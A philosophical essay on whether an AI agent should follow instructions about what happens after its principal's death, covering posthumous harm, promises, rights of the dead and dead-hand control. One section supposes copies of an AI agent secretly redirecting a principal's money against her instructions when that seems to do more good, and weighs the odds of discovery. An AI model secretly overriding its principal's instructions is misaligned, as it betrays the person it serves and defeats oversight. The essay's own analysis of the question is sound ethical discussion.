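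The time-of-desire view avoids that result, but as Steven Luper observes, people don't usually think they have got what they want until it happens. The view is also hard to apply to desires that someone has since abandoned. Duncan Purves proposes that the harm occurs at both times taken together. Eden Lin dates it to whichever comes later and adds that the person must exist then, which rules out posthumous harm.

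Defenders of posthumous harm mostly choose the time of the desire because this lets them keep the existence requirement. On that view, paying the niece's fees benefits Ruth during the years when she wanted them paid. On the time-of-object view, it benefits her, if at all, when each payment goes out, after she has died. The agent probably doesn't need to settle this dispute. It needs to know whether paying the fees makes Ruth's life as a whole go better, and defenders of the two views can agree on that while disagreeing about when the benefit occurs.

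### Parfit's stranger and remote wishes

The more practical difficulty is that the account seems to count too many things as benefits. If any fulfilled desire benefits its holder, then in Parfit's example he benefits when a sick stranger he once met, and wanted to be cured, recovers without his knowledge. Ott adds that, because he wants innocent people not to be killed, he would have to count himself among Hitler's victims even though he had not yet been born.

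The problem grows with the number of such desires people have and the time over which they can go unfulfilled. Benjamin Kultgen argues in *Posthumous Repugnancy* (2022) that if posthumous harm were possible, enough small harms over a long enough time could turn an excellent life into one not worth living. He finds this conclusion so unacceptable that he rejects posthumous harm altogether.

Parfit's Success Theory counts only desires about one's own life. This separates Zed's case from the stranger's, because what happens to Zed's remains is about Zed. It is less clear how the theory should treat people who devote their lives to something outside themselves. Christopher Belshaw asks how Venice's survival could be good for a dead woman who had worked to save it, even if she had sacrificed a lot for the city. Scarre answers that it depends on how closely she identified with the work. If saving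 Venice was her main reason for living and the city sinks a few years after her death, much of her life was in vain. That seems right, and it means a desire can become part of someone's life through what they do about it, whatever its subject.

Brad Hooker suggested a looser test, that the desire must make essential reference to the person who has it. A father's wish that *his* son should be happy would pass. Scarre objects that Aristotle may have loved his son Nicomachus for the boy's own sake, in which case his wish for the boy's happiness would not refer to himself. It would be perverse if Aristotle's love had to be more self-centred for him to benefit from Nicomachus's happiness.

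Another restriction is to count a person's aims instead of their desires. Parfit did nothing about the stranger's illness, so the cure was never one of his aims. Zed did make his wish known, and Heathwood treats that as enough to make cremation one of Zed's aims. But if making a wish known is enough, the restriction barely limits what an agent should count, because every instruction makes a wish known. If Parfit had sent an AI agent a one-line message asking it to pay for the stranger's treatment, the cure would have become one of his aims.

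It seems better to let the size of the benefit depend on how committed a person is to an aim. The town to which Ruth has sent money every month for twenty years would then matter more to how her life went than one she added to the list last week. The agent can estimate commitment from effort, but only roughly, because a person may care intensely about something that takes no effort, as Zed perhaps did about cremation.

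Overvold's restriction, to events that can occur only while the person exists, is much stricter. Under it, Zed's burial is not bad for him, because someone can bury him when he no longer exists. The restriction also excludes many events during a person's life. A sick child can recover whether or not her mother is alive, so even a living mother's wish for the recovery would not count.

People who share Overvold's doubts about posthumous benefit may welcome this rule, but it gives nobody else a reason to reject such benefit, because everyone else disputes those doubts.

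### Harms that do not depend on desire

Some philosophers explain posthumous harm without appealing to desires. Barbara Baum Levenbook, as Heathwood reports, gives the example of a woman who is sexually abused while in a coma. She feels nothing, but the abuse degrades her, and Levenbook holds that being degraded is bad for people in itself. She argues that sexually abusing a corpse degrades the dead person in the same way. Levenbook admits that her argument in *Welfare and Harm After Death* (2013) is not a complete case for posthumous harm. It aims to show that events can affect a person's welfare after that person has stopped existing, which many regard as necessary but not sufficient for harm.

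An objective account has an advantage when the person never formed a wish. Ruth may never have imagined that someone would circulate photographs of her corpse, and it would be odd if this made it harmless to do so. A desire theorist would have to find some more general wish, perhaps for respect, that the photographs frustrate.

It is harder to say when posthumous harm occurs. Immanuel Kant wrote that someone who slanders him a hundred years from now "injures me right now". A desire theorist can date the injury to the years when Kant cared about his reputation. But if slander is bad for people whether or not they care about their reputations, no part of their lives stands out as the time of the harm. Levenbook avoids taking a position on the timing, and Heathwood thinks this leaves out one of the main difficulties.

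Peter Railton raised a more general objection to objective goods. He thought that whatever is good for people must have some connection with what they would find attractive, at least if they were rational and well informed. To deny this would be to hold "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Suppose, for example, Ruth's diaries are brilliant and would make her famous. Aristotle reported that people counted honours among the good things that can come to the dead. If honour is good for Ruth whether or not she wants it, an agent could claim to benefit her by publishing the diaries she told it to delete.

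A defender could reply that betrayal is also on the list, and that it is bad enough to outweigh the good of fame. But the agent would then be choosing between goods that Ruth never mentioned, with no way to ask her. Railton's objection is weaker against Levenbook's own example, because the comatose woman's opinions about degradation hardly seem to matter to whether the abuse was bad for her. Degradation may therefore usefully supplement what a person wanted, but honour looks like a poor replacement for it.

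### What the different versions imply for Ruth

The table shows whether following each instruction would benefit Ruth herself. It leaves aside what the agent owes to anyone else.

| What counts | Diaries | School fees | Footpath | Empty house | Distant town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any desire | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Desires about her own life | Yes | Her part in it | Unclear | Unclear | Her part in it |
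| Aims she has acted on | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overvold's restriction | No | No | No | No | Her giving, while she lives |
| Objective goods | If reading them would degrade her | Perhaps | Unlikely | Unlikely | Perhaps |

The entries for aims assume that giving an instruction counts as acting on an aim. If an aim needs years of effort, the town does well and the empty house probably does badly, unless Ruth spent a long time protecting it.

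Ruth may want her niece to have a good education, or she may want to be the aunt who provided it, and the difference could affect what the agent does. If a scholarship covers the fees, the niece gets her education without Ruth's money, but Ruth's wish to provide it may go unfulfilled. On an objective account, the niece's success might benefit Ruth either way, since Aristotle also mentioned the fortunes of descendants.

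Ruth's wish about the footpath is awkward for any version of the view that counts this wish, because she asked for the path to stay open "for ever". A closure in eight hundred years would frustrate the wish, so the agent could never be sure of having fulfilled it. Hauskeller objects that on Pitcher's view a life could turn from good to bad and back for centuries as its projects fail and revive. Pitcher could answer that only our knowledge of the life changes, since it was always true that the projects would turn out as they did. Even so, perhaps nobody could ever know how well Ruth's life had gone.

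The payments to the town are easiest to defend while Ruth is alive, because she still exists to benefit from them. An agent that treats fulfilling her desires as a benefit to her also has to respect her wish not to hear about the money. Telling her that the payments had funded a new clinic might delight her, but it would still frustrate that wish.

This view differs most clearly from hedonism in the case of the diaries. Ruth wanted them gone and unread, so the agent would frustrate her wish by secretly keeping a copy, even if nobody ever opened the file.

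## The case that an instruction binds even if no one benefits

Someone who borrows ten pounds from a millionaire has to pay it back, even if the millionaire would never notice. The borrower owes the money because he agreed to repay it, whatever effect repayment has on the millionaire. Perhaps Ruth's agent has a duty of this kind. If so, it might have to delete her diaries even if Epicurus was right and nothing can benefit her any more.

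Such a duty could come from a promise, a right that Ruth held, or a general practice of carrying out the wishes of the dead. These grounds support different instructions, and some apply to software better than others do.

### Wrongs without harm

Ernest Partridge denied that anything can harm the dead, but he thought it plainly wrong to slander them or break promises made to them. Both claims can be true. For example, Zed's survivors can act wrongly by breaking a promise to him, even if this doesn't make him worse off. Heathwood also suggests that breaking the promise might be wrong because they would be acting on a principle they could not want everyone to follow.

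The combination is attractive because people resist the idea of posthumous wrongs less than the idea of posthumous harms, as Barbara Baum Levenbook has noted. But Heathwood points out that the Problem of the Missing Subject may affect both. Someone who thinks Zed must exist on the day of the burial to be harmed by it that day may also think he must exist to have his rights violated that day. A philosopher who finds posthumous harm absurd could also conclude that the survivors do Zed no wrong at all.

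Pitcher's answer, that the victim is the person as she was in life, seems easier to accept for wrongs than for harms. If you break a promise, it is natural to suppose that you wrong the person you made it to, as she was when you made it, and this doesn't require identifying a time when her life got worse.

### Deathbed promises

Suppose Ruth, shortly before she dies, asks her brother to burn her diaries unread, and he agrees. Most people would think he now has a duty he did not have before. Ruth wanted the same thing all along, so the duty must come from his agreement. His answer may also have stopped her from asking someone else.

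A man who has made a promise to a woman can normally ask her to release him. After she dies he cannot, so the promise becomes harder to get out of, even though on some theories she can no longer gain from it.

A sceptic might reply that the promise lapses because there is no one left to hold him to it. For many promises about money, lawyers can answer that the right to payment passes to someone else. Smolensky's *Rights of the Dead* cites a 1958 Michigan case in which a woman had agreed to leave stock to her niece's father. He died before her, she failed to leave the stock, and the court let the niece collect damages from the woman's estate. It is harder to see who could inherit Ruth's claim to have the diaries burned, because she wanted nobody to have them.

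Franchitti (2026), in *I Owe It To Her*, tries to explain such duties without assuming that the dead person still exists. On this account, people who love each other commit themselves to each other's interests and do not expect the commitment to end when one of them dies. Someone whose friend loved purple and hated yellow would therefore bring purple flowers to the grave. Franchitti concedes that this commitment may not be an obligation in the traditional sense, because the person it would be owed to no longer exists, but argues that it is still morally binding.

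The account explains why Ruth's brother should keep his promise, but not why a solicitor who met her that week and made the same promise also seems to have a duty to keep it. Affection may explain why people *want* to keep promises to the dead, but it can't be the only reason they should.

Some deathbed promises seem to bind only weakly. Lam, in *Is it Moral to Respect the Wishes of the Dead*, observes that the state will not enforce a promise never to remarry, even one made to a dying spouse. Many people would also hardly blame a widow who fell in love ten years later. So a promise can give someone a reason to keep it without settling whether they should.

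Ruth's will is not a promise to her niece, as Brassington (2019) shows in *On Rights of Inheritance and Bequest*. If Ruth had promised to pay the school fees and then changed her mind, her niece could complain that she had broken her word. But if Ruth had only put the fees in her will, she could take them out again without breaking any promise. The executor is therefore bound by a different promise, the one they made to Ruth by accepting the job.

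### Who promises when the agent is software?

Now suppose Ruth gives the same instruction to her AI agent, and it replies, "I will delete them." It is not obvious that anyone has promised her anything.

The system itself might have made the promise, since it produced the words and may act on them years later. But making a promise normally means taking on an obligation and being answerable for failing to meet it, and it is much less clear that software can do this. The developer may also replace the underlying model several times before Ruth dies, which would make it hard to identify the system that made the promise.

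The company that built or runs the agent is a better candidate. If it advertises a service that carries out people's instructions after they die, and Ruth pays for it, the company has invited her to rely on it. That commitment would still hold if the company replaced the model. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant has promised much less, and nobody who works there knows about Ruth's house or has agreed to keep it empty.

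It is also possible that no one has promised. Ruth may have done something closer to setting a timer on a garden sprinkler, which makes no promise to run. These are inferences from how promises work between people, but they suggest that a promise is a weaker ground for an AI agent's duty than for a human executor's, unless a company or a person has agreed to see the instruction through. Without such an agreement, any duty to carry it out has to come from something other than a promise.

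### Rights after death

In the strict sense, Ruth has a right if someone else owes her a duty. Bowen (2022), in *The Interest Theory of Rights at the Margins*, distinguishes duties owed *to* the dead from duties that merely concern them. Similarly, my duty not to hurt my neighbour's dog concerns the dog, but I might owe that duty to my neighbour. If people break a duty they owe to Ruth, they wrong her, and others can resent it on her behalf.

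Philosophers have two main theories of what makes a duty owed to someone. According to the will theory, the person must have some control over the duty, such as the power to waive it or insist on it. While Ruth is competent, she can cancel the payments to the town or demand that they continue, so she has a right to them. After her death she can do neither. Hillel Steiner therefore concluded that "Dead and future persons have no rights" (quoted in the blog post *Can Dead People Have Rights?*, 2008). He still thought we have serious moral duties regarding the dead, and allowed that there could be good utilitarian reasons for letting people leave property to others.

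Ruth's rights as an owner explain why nobody may take the house from her while she is alive, but they do not explain why anyone must follow her orders about it after she dies. Brassington explains why a will theorist cannot easily derive that duty from an owner's right to do as she likes with her property. When Ruth sends money to the town, she makes a gift by giving up something she owns. A bequest instead lets her keep everything until she dies, and Steiner suspected that people leave property by will precisely because they don't want to give it up yet. By the time the bequest takes effect, Ruth can no longer own or choose anything.

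A common objection to the will theory is that it leaves out too many people. As Bowen notes, it has trouble recognising the rights of very young children and of some people with Alzheimer's disease. If Ruth developed severe dementia, the theory seems to imply that she would no longer have even a right not to be hit. Will theorists can reply that the law should still protect her, and that they deny only that this protection is her right. This position is consistent, but it is a strange way to describe what is wrong with hitting her.

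According to the interest theory, Ruth has a right if someone's duty protects an interest of hers, whether or not she can control that duty. Smolensky, drawing on Matthew Kramer, argues that some interests survive death, such as interests in one's reputation and the survival of one's children. She adapts an example from Joel Feinberg in which a man walks harmlessly across someone's land without the owner's knowledge. The next day the owner permanently loses mental capacity. A guardian who later learns of the trespass can sue on the owner's behalf, so a person can have a legal right without awareness or the ability to choose. However, the owner in this example is still alive.

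Smolensky does not think every interest survives death. A secret hope of personal achievement dies with the person, and the law cannot protect a wish if nobody remembers it and no record exists. Death also makes some rights impossible to exercise, such as the right to vote. Even an interest that survives may not deserve legal protection. Smolensky's example is a wish to have one's flower garden tended forever, which is quite close to Ruth's wish about the footpath.

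Judges often say that the dead have rights, and Smolensky takes this as evidence that the law respects the dead for their own sake, not only to influence the living. American law is inconsistent about this. Smith (2020), in *The Constitution After Death*, criticises a rule that denies the dead any constitutional protection, and points to a long common-law tradition of protecting their dignity and wills. A legal system can therefore treat the dead as right-holders, but this does not show that anyone morally owes them anything, because legal systems also treat companies as right-holders.

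Kramer argues that the dead remain present in other people's lives through memories, influence and the possessions they leave. Bowen objects that this makes the rights of the dead depend on how famous they are. Shakespeare would keep his rights for centuries, while a woman who died without friends or family would have none, although the two would have had equal standing if they had lived at the same time. Bowen also objects that Kramer counts a right wherever a duty protects someone's interests, even if those interests are no part of the reason for the duty. He imagines kidnappers who will kill all their captives if any of them refuses to work. Each captive has a duty to work, and the kidnappers benefit, but it would be absurd to say that the captives owe them the work.

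Bowen concludes that, at least for moral rights, Ruth's own interests must help to justify the duty. He thinks the dead have such interests, for the reasons desire theorists and objective list theorists give. But this brings back the dispute about well-being, because a hedonist who denies that the agent can benefit Ruth after her death will also deny that she has any interest for the agent to protect.

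Victor Tadros, whom Bowen discusses, thinks that people have interests in more than how well their lives go. For example, they have an interest in being free from paternalistic interference with their choices, even when it would benefit them. If he is correct, Ruth could have a right to have her diaries deleted even if publishing them would do her more good. That would be the kind of duty this view needs, but its defenders would still have to explain how she can hold the right after she has ceased to exist.

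### The confidence of the living

Partridge's explanation does not depend on a right that outlasts its holder. He asks why anyone should have carried out the will of Alfred Nobel, whose fortune pays for the Nobel Prizes. If Nobel's family had overturned the will and spent the money on hospitals and orphanages, Nobel's life would have been no different. But the family would have given other people a reason to overturn wills in the same way. If this became common and people knew about it, they would stop trusting others to carry out their plans, and few would make any. In such a society, Nobel might never have set up the prizes.

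This argument therefore rests on benefits to the living, but those benefits come from the general practice of following such instructions, so one instruction can be worth following even if nobody gains from that instance. It depends on the claim that people would act differently if they didn't trust others to carry out their wishes, which Partridge supports with an imagined history of Nobel's reasoning. The claim is plausible for large gifts, because people who distrusted their executors could spend the money or give it away during their lives. It is less plausible for diaries, which Ruth would probably have kept anyway.

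It is also doubtful that Partridge's argument shows how anyone can wrong *the dead*. If the reason to respect Nobel's will is that living people need to trust one another, the duty concerns Nobel but does not seem to be owed to him. Partridge expected the objection that a decent person who refuses to speak ill of a dead friend thinks "I owe it to poor George", not "I must protect the institution of reputation". He answered that he was explaining what justifies the feeling, and that decent people need not have the justification in mind. This is fair, but his claim is still weaker than Nagel's view that breaking a deathbed promise injures the dead man himself.

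### Smart's desert island

If the point of keeping promises to the dead is to preserve trust, it is hard to see what is wrong with breaking one in secret. Smart's *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956) discusses a case that isolates this problem.

Two friends are stranded on a desert island, and one of them is dying. The other promises to give the dying man's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, he realises that a hospital could do more good with the money. No one else knows about the promise, so the jockey club isn't expecting the money, and breaking the promise would not weaken anyone's trust.

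Smart defended what is now called act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, and he concluded that the money should go to the hospital. Against this he weighed the survivor's discomfort at having to lie about his friend's wishes, and the chance that the survivor might become slightly less reliable about other promises. Smart was fairly sure that he himself would keep the promise out of habit. He also thought that if the truth came out, people would be right to condemn the survivor, because condemning promise-breakers is useful even when a particular breach did some good.

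Rule consequentialists judge an act by whether it follows the rules that would have the best consequences if people generally accepted them. They can compare "keep your promises to the dying" with "keep your promises to the dying unless you can secretly do more good by breaking them". If everyone knew that people followed the second rule, a dying man would have little reason to believe his friend. So the first rule is probably better, and it requires the survivor to pay the jockey club.

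Smart called this kind of reasoning "superstitious rule-worship". He compared a moral rule to a nautical almanac that gives a ship's correct position 99 per cent of the time. A sailor in a hurry should use the almanac, but one who has worked out the position directly and is sure of the result would be foolish to steer by the almanac when the two disagree.

Comparing promises to an almanac is a little unfair, because much of the good that promises do comes from people's trust in them, whereas an almanac does not become more accurate because sailors trust it. But this difference does not help the rule consequentialist, because in Smart's story people's trust survives even if the promise is broken. She must hold that the survivor should follow the best public rule even when breaking it would not harm the public, and Smart can reasonably ask her to justify that.

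Deontologists, who think that some duties do not depend on consequences, can reply more directly that the survivor gave his word and his friend died relying on it. The fortune was also the friend's, and the survivor controls it only because he made the promise. Secrecy makes the breach worse because it requires him to lie about what his friend wanted. A deontologist can still allow him to break the promise in some cases, for instance if patients would die without the money, but not merely to do somewhat more good.

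The island case therefore shows a limit of Partridge's argument. Anyone who thinks the survivor should pay the jockey club, even though nobody will ever find out, needs another reason, and the most obvious one is the promise itself.

### Whether an AI agent can keep a secret like this

Smart's survivor makes a single choice, and nobody else is in his position. An AI agent may be one of many copies of the same model, acting for thousands of principals. If it would redirect Ruth's money whenever that seemed to do more good and nobody could tell, the other copies would probably do the same in similar cases. This is an inference about AI agents that Smart did not discuss, but it makes a large difference to his argument.

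Suppose that each secret breach has a one in a thousand chance of coming to light, independently of the others. The survivor on the island could reasonably ignore that risk. But if the copies secretly breach the instructions of *n* principals, the chance that at least one breach comes to light is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 63 per cent for a thousand principals and over 99.99 per cent for ten thousand. People could also infer from one discovery how the agent treats everybody else's instructions, whereas they could infer little about other castaways from one who was dishonest.

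Smart's own reasoning about a drought supports the same conclusion. He imagined a man who secretly waters some flowers, against an official order, and gives them anonymously to a home for old ladies. Most people are obeying the order, so the water he uses makes no difference. But if everyone in a society could be expected to reason as he does, they would all water their flowers if he did. Smart concluded that nobody in that society would be rational to water their flowers, even without the order. Copies of one model resemble that society more closely than any group of people has.

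The inference is weaker if owners have customised their copies or given them different information, since those copies may behave differently. It is also weaker if an agent would break faith only in extremely rare circumstances, because *n* would then be small. And if all the breaches somehow stayed hidden, the living would be as confident as before, so the practice argument would give no reason to object to them. Anyone who believes that a hidden breach still wrongs Ruth has to appeal to a promise or a right.

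The practice argument also doesn't require an agent to obey every instruction. People can plan with confidence if they know in advance what an agent will and won't do. A company could announce that its agents will pay school fees and delete diaries but will not keep sound houses empty, much as courts sometimes refuse to carry out wasteful instructions in wills. Ruth could then look for a human executor willing to board up the house, or decide while she was alive what else to do with it.

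## The case against letting the dead direct the living

Even if a promise or a right gives Ruth some claim over what happens after she dies, the people who come after her have claims too. Critics of dead-hand control, the power of the dead to decide what happens to property or how the living must act, can accept that Ruth's wishes count for something and still hold that the living may overrule many of them.

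### Orders that outlast the facts

In his 1757 article *Fondation* for the French *Encyclopédie*, the economist Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot attacked the custom of setting up foundations. These were funds meant to serve a founder's chosen purpose forever, such as saying masses or feeding the poor. He doubted that even a well-meaning founder could predict a gift's long-term effects.

His stronger argument applies even if the founder made no mistake. The Crusades had inspired countless foundations that became useless when the wars ended, and leper hospitals still covered Europe although leprosy had almost disappeared. Money had also lost value. An income of one pound had originally meant twelve ounces of silver, but by 1757 it brought in less than a seventy-third of that, and silver itself bought only a third as much as before Europeans reached America. The income was therefore worth less than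 one two-hundredth of its original value. He complained that when a hospital's income shrank in this way, it cut beds and kept its chaplains.

Lam's modern examples of conditions a dead donor can impose include a professorship in parapsychology and a wing reserved for people of Confederate ancestry. Even a sensible purpose can become obsolete, since funding cancer research is good only while cancer exists.

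But some old gifts still work well. In lectures given in 1955 and reviewed in Bogert's *Public Policy and the Dead Hand* (1956), the property lawyer Lewis Simes pointed to Sailors' Snug Harbor, a charity for retired seamen that dated from 1801 and was still doing much good. Changed circumstances are therefore a better objection to narrow instructions than to old ones. An agent told to look after sailors can still do so after sailing ships disappear, but an instruction to keep a house boarded up leaves no room to adapt.

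### Nobody to persuade

Living owners also give foolish orders, but if Ruth boarded up her house while she was alive, her neighbours could argue with her, she would have to pay for somewhere else to live, and she might give in. After her death, she bears none of the cost and cannot change her mind.

Turgot preferred associations of living subscribers for this reason. Subscribers could watch how their money was spent and stop paying if someone misused it, and they stopped giving when the need ended. He praised the people of Bayeux, who had joined together to find work for beggars who could work and give alms to the rest. A foundation's staff had a guaranteed income, so they faced no such pressure. Inspectors would not help much, because they also become lazy or take a share of the profits, and "supervisors themselves would need to be supervised". An AI agent might never lose interest as hospital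 staff do, but their loss of interest was one of the ways outdated orders used to lapse.

A living donor can give up this kind of supervision too, as Ruth does with her payments to the distant town. She has forbidden reports, so she will not learn if the town grows rich or a corrupt official takes the money, but unlike a dead donor, she can still ask.

The usual reply is that people who expect the living to overrule them may save less and give less, as Partridge argued about Alfred Nobel's will. This is a good reason to follow most wills, but a weak reason to follow any will forever. Few donors can care so much about what happens in three hundred years that they would withhold a gift if its terms were safe for only fifty. Similarly, copyright can encourage authors to write even though it eventually expires.

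### People with present needs

Land that serves a dead person's purpose cannot be used for anything else. Turgot feared that foundations would eventually absorb all private property. He wrote that if everyone who had ever lived had a tombstone, people would have had to knock the tombstones down to find land to farm.

Simes was much less worried about this in 1955. As Bogert explains, Simes thought that most property under long-term control was in trusts whose trustees could sell it and buy something else, so land and shares kept circulating. But the trustees usually could not spend the capital on ordinary goods or risk it on a new venture. Some settlors also ordered trustees to save the income for decades, so that future people would enjoy it instead of present ones. Simes expected taxes, mismanagement and bad luck to keep such funds smaller than people feared.

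The economic objection is therefore weaker than it was in Turgot's day, though it still applies to Ruth's house, which the agent may not sell or rent out. It hardly applies to the school fees, because that instruction gives money to a living child, and Ruth could have spent it all on herself.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

*Turgot, the Fondations and the question of social needs* describes public utility as Turgot's only test, and he concluded that governments could redirect or abolish old foundations. John Stuart Mill discussed state interference with church and corporation property in an 1833 essay, reprinted in *Dissertations and discussions* (1905).

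Thomas Jefferson argued from rights instead in his September 1789 letter to James Madison. He thought it self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use something and take what it produces without owning it. On his view, land reverts to society when its owner dies. Society may then pass it to a child, a creditor or whoever the will names, but that person receives it under a law of the living, not because the dead had a natural right to pass it on.

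Jefferson then tried to calculate how long one generation could bind the next. He began with an artificial case in which everyone in a generation turns 21 on the same day and dies on the same day 34 years later. At 21 they could take on debts for 34 years, and at 54 for only one.

Real generations overlap, so Jefferson asked how long it takes for half of the adults alive at any moment to die. He used a table of 23,994 deaths compiled by the French naturalist Buffon and imagined a society with that many births every year. It would always have 348,417 people over 21, half of whom would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. After that, most of the people who had agreed to a debt would be gone. He concluded that no nation could validly borrow for longer, and that every law and constitution also expired after 19 years.

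The 19-year figure depends on how long people live. If everyone lived to exactly 85 and births stayed level, the same method would give 32 years. The figure also applies only to decisions that a whole society makes, so it doesn't give Ruth 19 years of control after her death. By natural right her control ends on the day she dies, and anything beyond that is a concession from the living.

Jefferson thought the power to repeal old laws was not enough to keep the living free, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can all block a repeal. A law that expires by itself is easier to manage. The same is true of foundations, which Turgot thought outlived their usefulness partly because some people profited from them and everyone else put off the trouble of closing them. An AI agent that stops unless someone renews its instructions would therefore leave the living freer than one that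 continues until someone objects.

According to the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, Madison objected that improvements made by the dead create a debt for the living who benefit from them. This is a good argument against a fixed limit of 19 years. If a bridge will last sixty years, it seems fair that people who cross it in the fiftieth should help pay for it. But the debt should bear some relation to the benefit. Whoever inherits Ruth's land may owe her something for draining it, but it is hard to see why that would include keeping a footpath open forever.

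### An equal turn at deciding

Simes kept a milder version of Jefferson's idea. According to Bogert, Simes defended the rule against perpetuities, which limits how long a gift of property may remain uncertain, as a fair balance between the wishes of present owners and those of future owners. Some American states have since allowed trusts to last for centuries or forever, and *Curtailing Dead-Hand Control* (Waggoner, 2010) reports that the American Law Institute called this trend ill advised in 2010.

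Anyone who thinks the dead have a right to direct their wealth must explain why they have no right to vote. Ruth could leave instructions for her vote as easily as for her house, yet nobody proposes to count it after she dies. Lam (2019) argues that posthumous rights to wealth have no sound principled justification and that the institutions enforcing them are morally illegitimate. A defender could say that a will, unlike a vote, governs only what the testator owned. That answer is more convincing for Ruth's diaries than for land that other people will need.

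Another defence appeals to reciprocity. The Capital Research Center, which defends donors' intentions, quotes Lam's own explanation that people protect the wishes of the dead because they want future people to preserve their own values in turn. Lam calls this an existential fear, but it could also be a fair bargain in which each generation obeys the last and is obeyed by the next.

Whether the bargain is fair depends on how long the orders last. Suppose each generation permanently ties up a tenth of the land that is still free. The first generation directs 10 per cent of all the land and is bound by no earlier orders. By the twentieth, earlier generations have tied up about 86 per cent, so it can direct little more than 1 per cent. If orders lapsed after one generation, each generation could direct a tenth. Reciprocity therefore supports following the wishes of the recently dead, but counts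 against perpetual orders.

Edmund Burke described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. Some worthwhile projects, such as a cathedral or an oak forest, take longer than a lifetime, and nobody would begin one if an heir could simply sell the stone or fell the trees. This is a serious reply to Jefferson, and it justifies giving such projects some protection against sudden changes of mind. But Burke's partnership also includes the unborn, and a cathedral needs each generation of builders to go on wanting it. A review every few decades would therefore fit his view at least as well as an order that nobody may ever change.

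### When small wishes add up

Kultgen's argument that small posthumous harms could add up to ruin an excellent life rests on the case of Rosa. She dies contented at a hundred, having achieved everything she set out to do. She had one weak wish about the future, that people would say only good things about her. Her neighbours decide that she was the Antichrist and found a cult that denounces her every day for thousands of years.

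Suppose, using invented numbers, that Rosa's life contained a million units of good and that each denunciation takes away one. At one denunciation a day, her wonderful life would cease to have been worth living after about 2,740 years. The result is no better if the harm falls at the time of the desire, as Pitcher thought, because her life would then have stopped being worth living as soon as she formed the wish. Kultgen also thinks that a man who has had an excellent life, and has a few hours left, could not reasonably fear that small harms after his death would make it not worth living.

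One could accept that posthumous harm exists but hold that no amount of it can outweigh any harm during life. Kultgen objects that this makes posthumous harm trivial, since an executor could then ignore a will to avoid the slight nuisance of signing a form.

Perhaps each repetition does slightly less harm. If each denunciation of Rosa did 0.1 per cent less harm than the last, the total could never exceed 1,000 units and her life would be safe. Kultgen replies with the case of a travelling salesman who moves to a new region every three months for thirty years, followed by someone who secretly slanders him in each one. The salesman never finds out and cares about his reputation as much as ever, so it is hard to explain why the 120th slander should be less bad for him than the first. A cap on the total faces a similar difficulty, because at some point one more identical slander would do no harm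 at all.

The strength of the desire could itself set a cap, though. Rosa's wish was weak, so fulfilling it completely would have added only a little to her life, and perhaps frustrating it completely can take away only a little. Kultgen compares two men whose partners are secretly unfaithful. One partner kisses someone else once, and the other has a long affair. If unknown harms exist, the affair is surely worse. This cap can allow for that, because the affair frustrates the second man's wish more thoroughly. It implies that the later slanders add almost no harm, but this seems easier to accept than a cult cancelling out a hundred good years.

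Capping the harm to each person does not help when the dead and the living conflict, because the number of dead people keeps growing. Jefferson's imaginary society can illustrate this. Every year 10,675 of its members turn 21 and, because the population is constant, the same number of adults die. After 33 years the dead adults outnumber the living ones, and after a thousand years there are almost 31 for each living adult. Suppose all the dead wanted a certain field left empty and all the living want a hospital there. Even if the hospital mattered twenty times as much to each living adult as the field did to each dead one, the combined preferences of the dead would outweigh those of the living after about 650 years.

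One response is to discount old wishes. If a wish lost 5 per cent of its weight every year, all the dead adults together could never count for more than 213,500 living ones, and any rate above about 3.1 per cent would keep them in a permanent minority. But the rate is hard to justify. Heathwood considers the idea that past harms matter less. Parfit illustrated this with a patient who doesn't know whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour tomorrow. It seems reasonable for him to hope that he had the ten hours yesterday. Heathwood doubts that other people should share this bias on the patient's behalf, or that it extends from pain to frustrated wishes. The bias would also reduce the weight of all past harms equally, however old they are, so it would only delay the date when the dead outweigh the living.

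Another answer is that mild wishes, however many, cannot outweigh a serious need. A patient who will die without the hospital has a stronger claim than any one of the dead, and on this view the number of dead doesn't matter. People who think enough small benefits can justify a large sacrifice will reject this, and anyone who accepts it has to decide which needs are serious. It still looks like the best of these answers, because it does not require wishes to fade at some arbitrary rate, and it lets Ruth's wishes count when little is at stake for anyone else.

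### Which of Ruth's instructions survive

The boarded-up house is the clearest refusal. Ruth's wish could count for something and still lose to a family's need for a home.

The agent should pay the niece's school fees, because they help a living person and end when her education does. It should treat "school fees" as a purpose and adjust the amount as prices rise, or she could be left with too little money, as Turgot's hospitals were.

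Walkers can keep the footpath for as long as it is useful, but the words "for ever" have to be removed. The next owner might need to move the path because a riverbank has collapsed, and Ruth cannot judge that now. It would be sensible for the arrangement to lapse after some period unless the people then living renew it.

While Ruth is alive, the payments to the town don't involve the dead directing the living, and she is free not to find out the results. If she wants the payments to continue after her death, someone living should check whether the town still needs the money.

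Deleting the diaries is harder to classify. It uses up no land and leaves nobody with continuing orders to obey, but it permanently prevents later people from deciding differently. Ruth could have burned them herself the day before she died, which would also have left her family no choice. On balance, under this view, the agent could delete them unless a living person seriously needed something in them, such as a record of an inherited illness.

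## Whether a preference outlasts the person who held it

Even if a family's need for a home outweighs Ruth's wish to keep her house empty, her wish still counts for something. A more basic objection is that once she has died, there is no wish left to weigh. Heathwood quotes a 1979 passage in which the philosopher Richard Brandt raised this difficulty about living people. Suppose Brandt's six-year-old son decides he would like to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. Brandt thought someone planning for the boy's lifetime well-being hardly needs to consider this wish, and he added that adults ignore their own past desires too.

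If the son has lost interest by the time he is fifty, missing the ride doesn't seem to harm him. But people's wishes about what happens after their deaths are also gone by the time anyone can fulfil them. Anyone who thinks that burying Zed harms him therefore has to explain why his wish for cremation still counts when the son's wish does not. Heathwood discusses four responses, and Ruth's agent should act quite differently depending on which is right.

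### Counting only desires that people still have

The simplest response is concurrentism, the view that a frustrated desire harms someone only if they still have the desire at the time it concerns. If a tennis player wants tomorrow's match to stay dry, rain is bad for her only if she still wants that during the match. This view implies that missing the ride doesn't harm the son, but also that Zed isn't harmed when his survivors bury him.

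Concurrentists and hedonists agree that Ruth's agent can no longer benefit her after her death. While she is alive, a concurrentist, unlike a hedonist, can hold that the payments to the distant town benefit her every month because she still wants them to arrive, even though she never hears about them.

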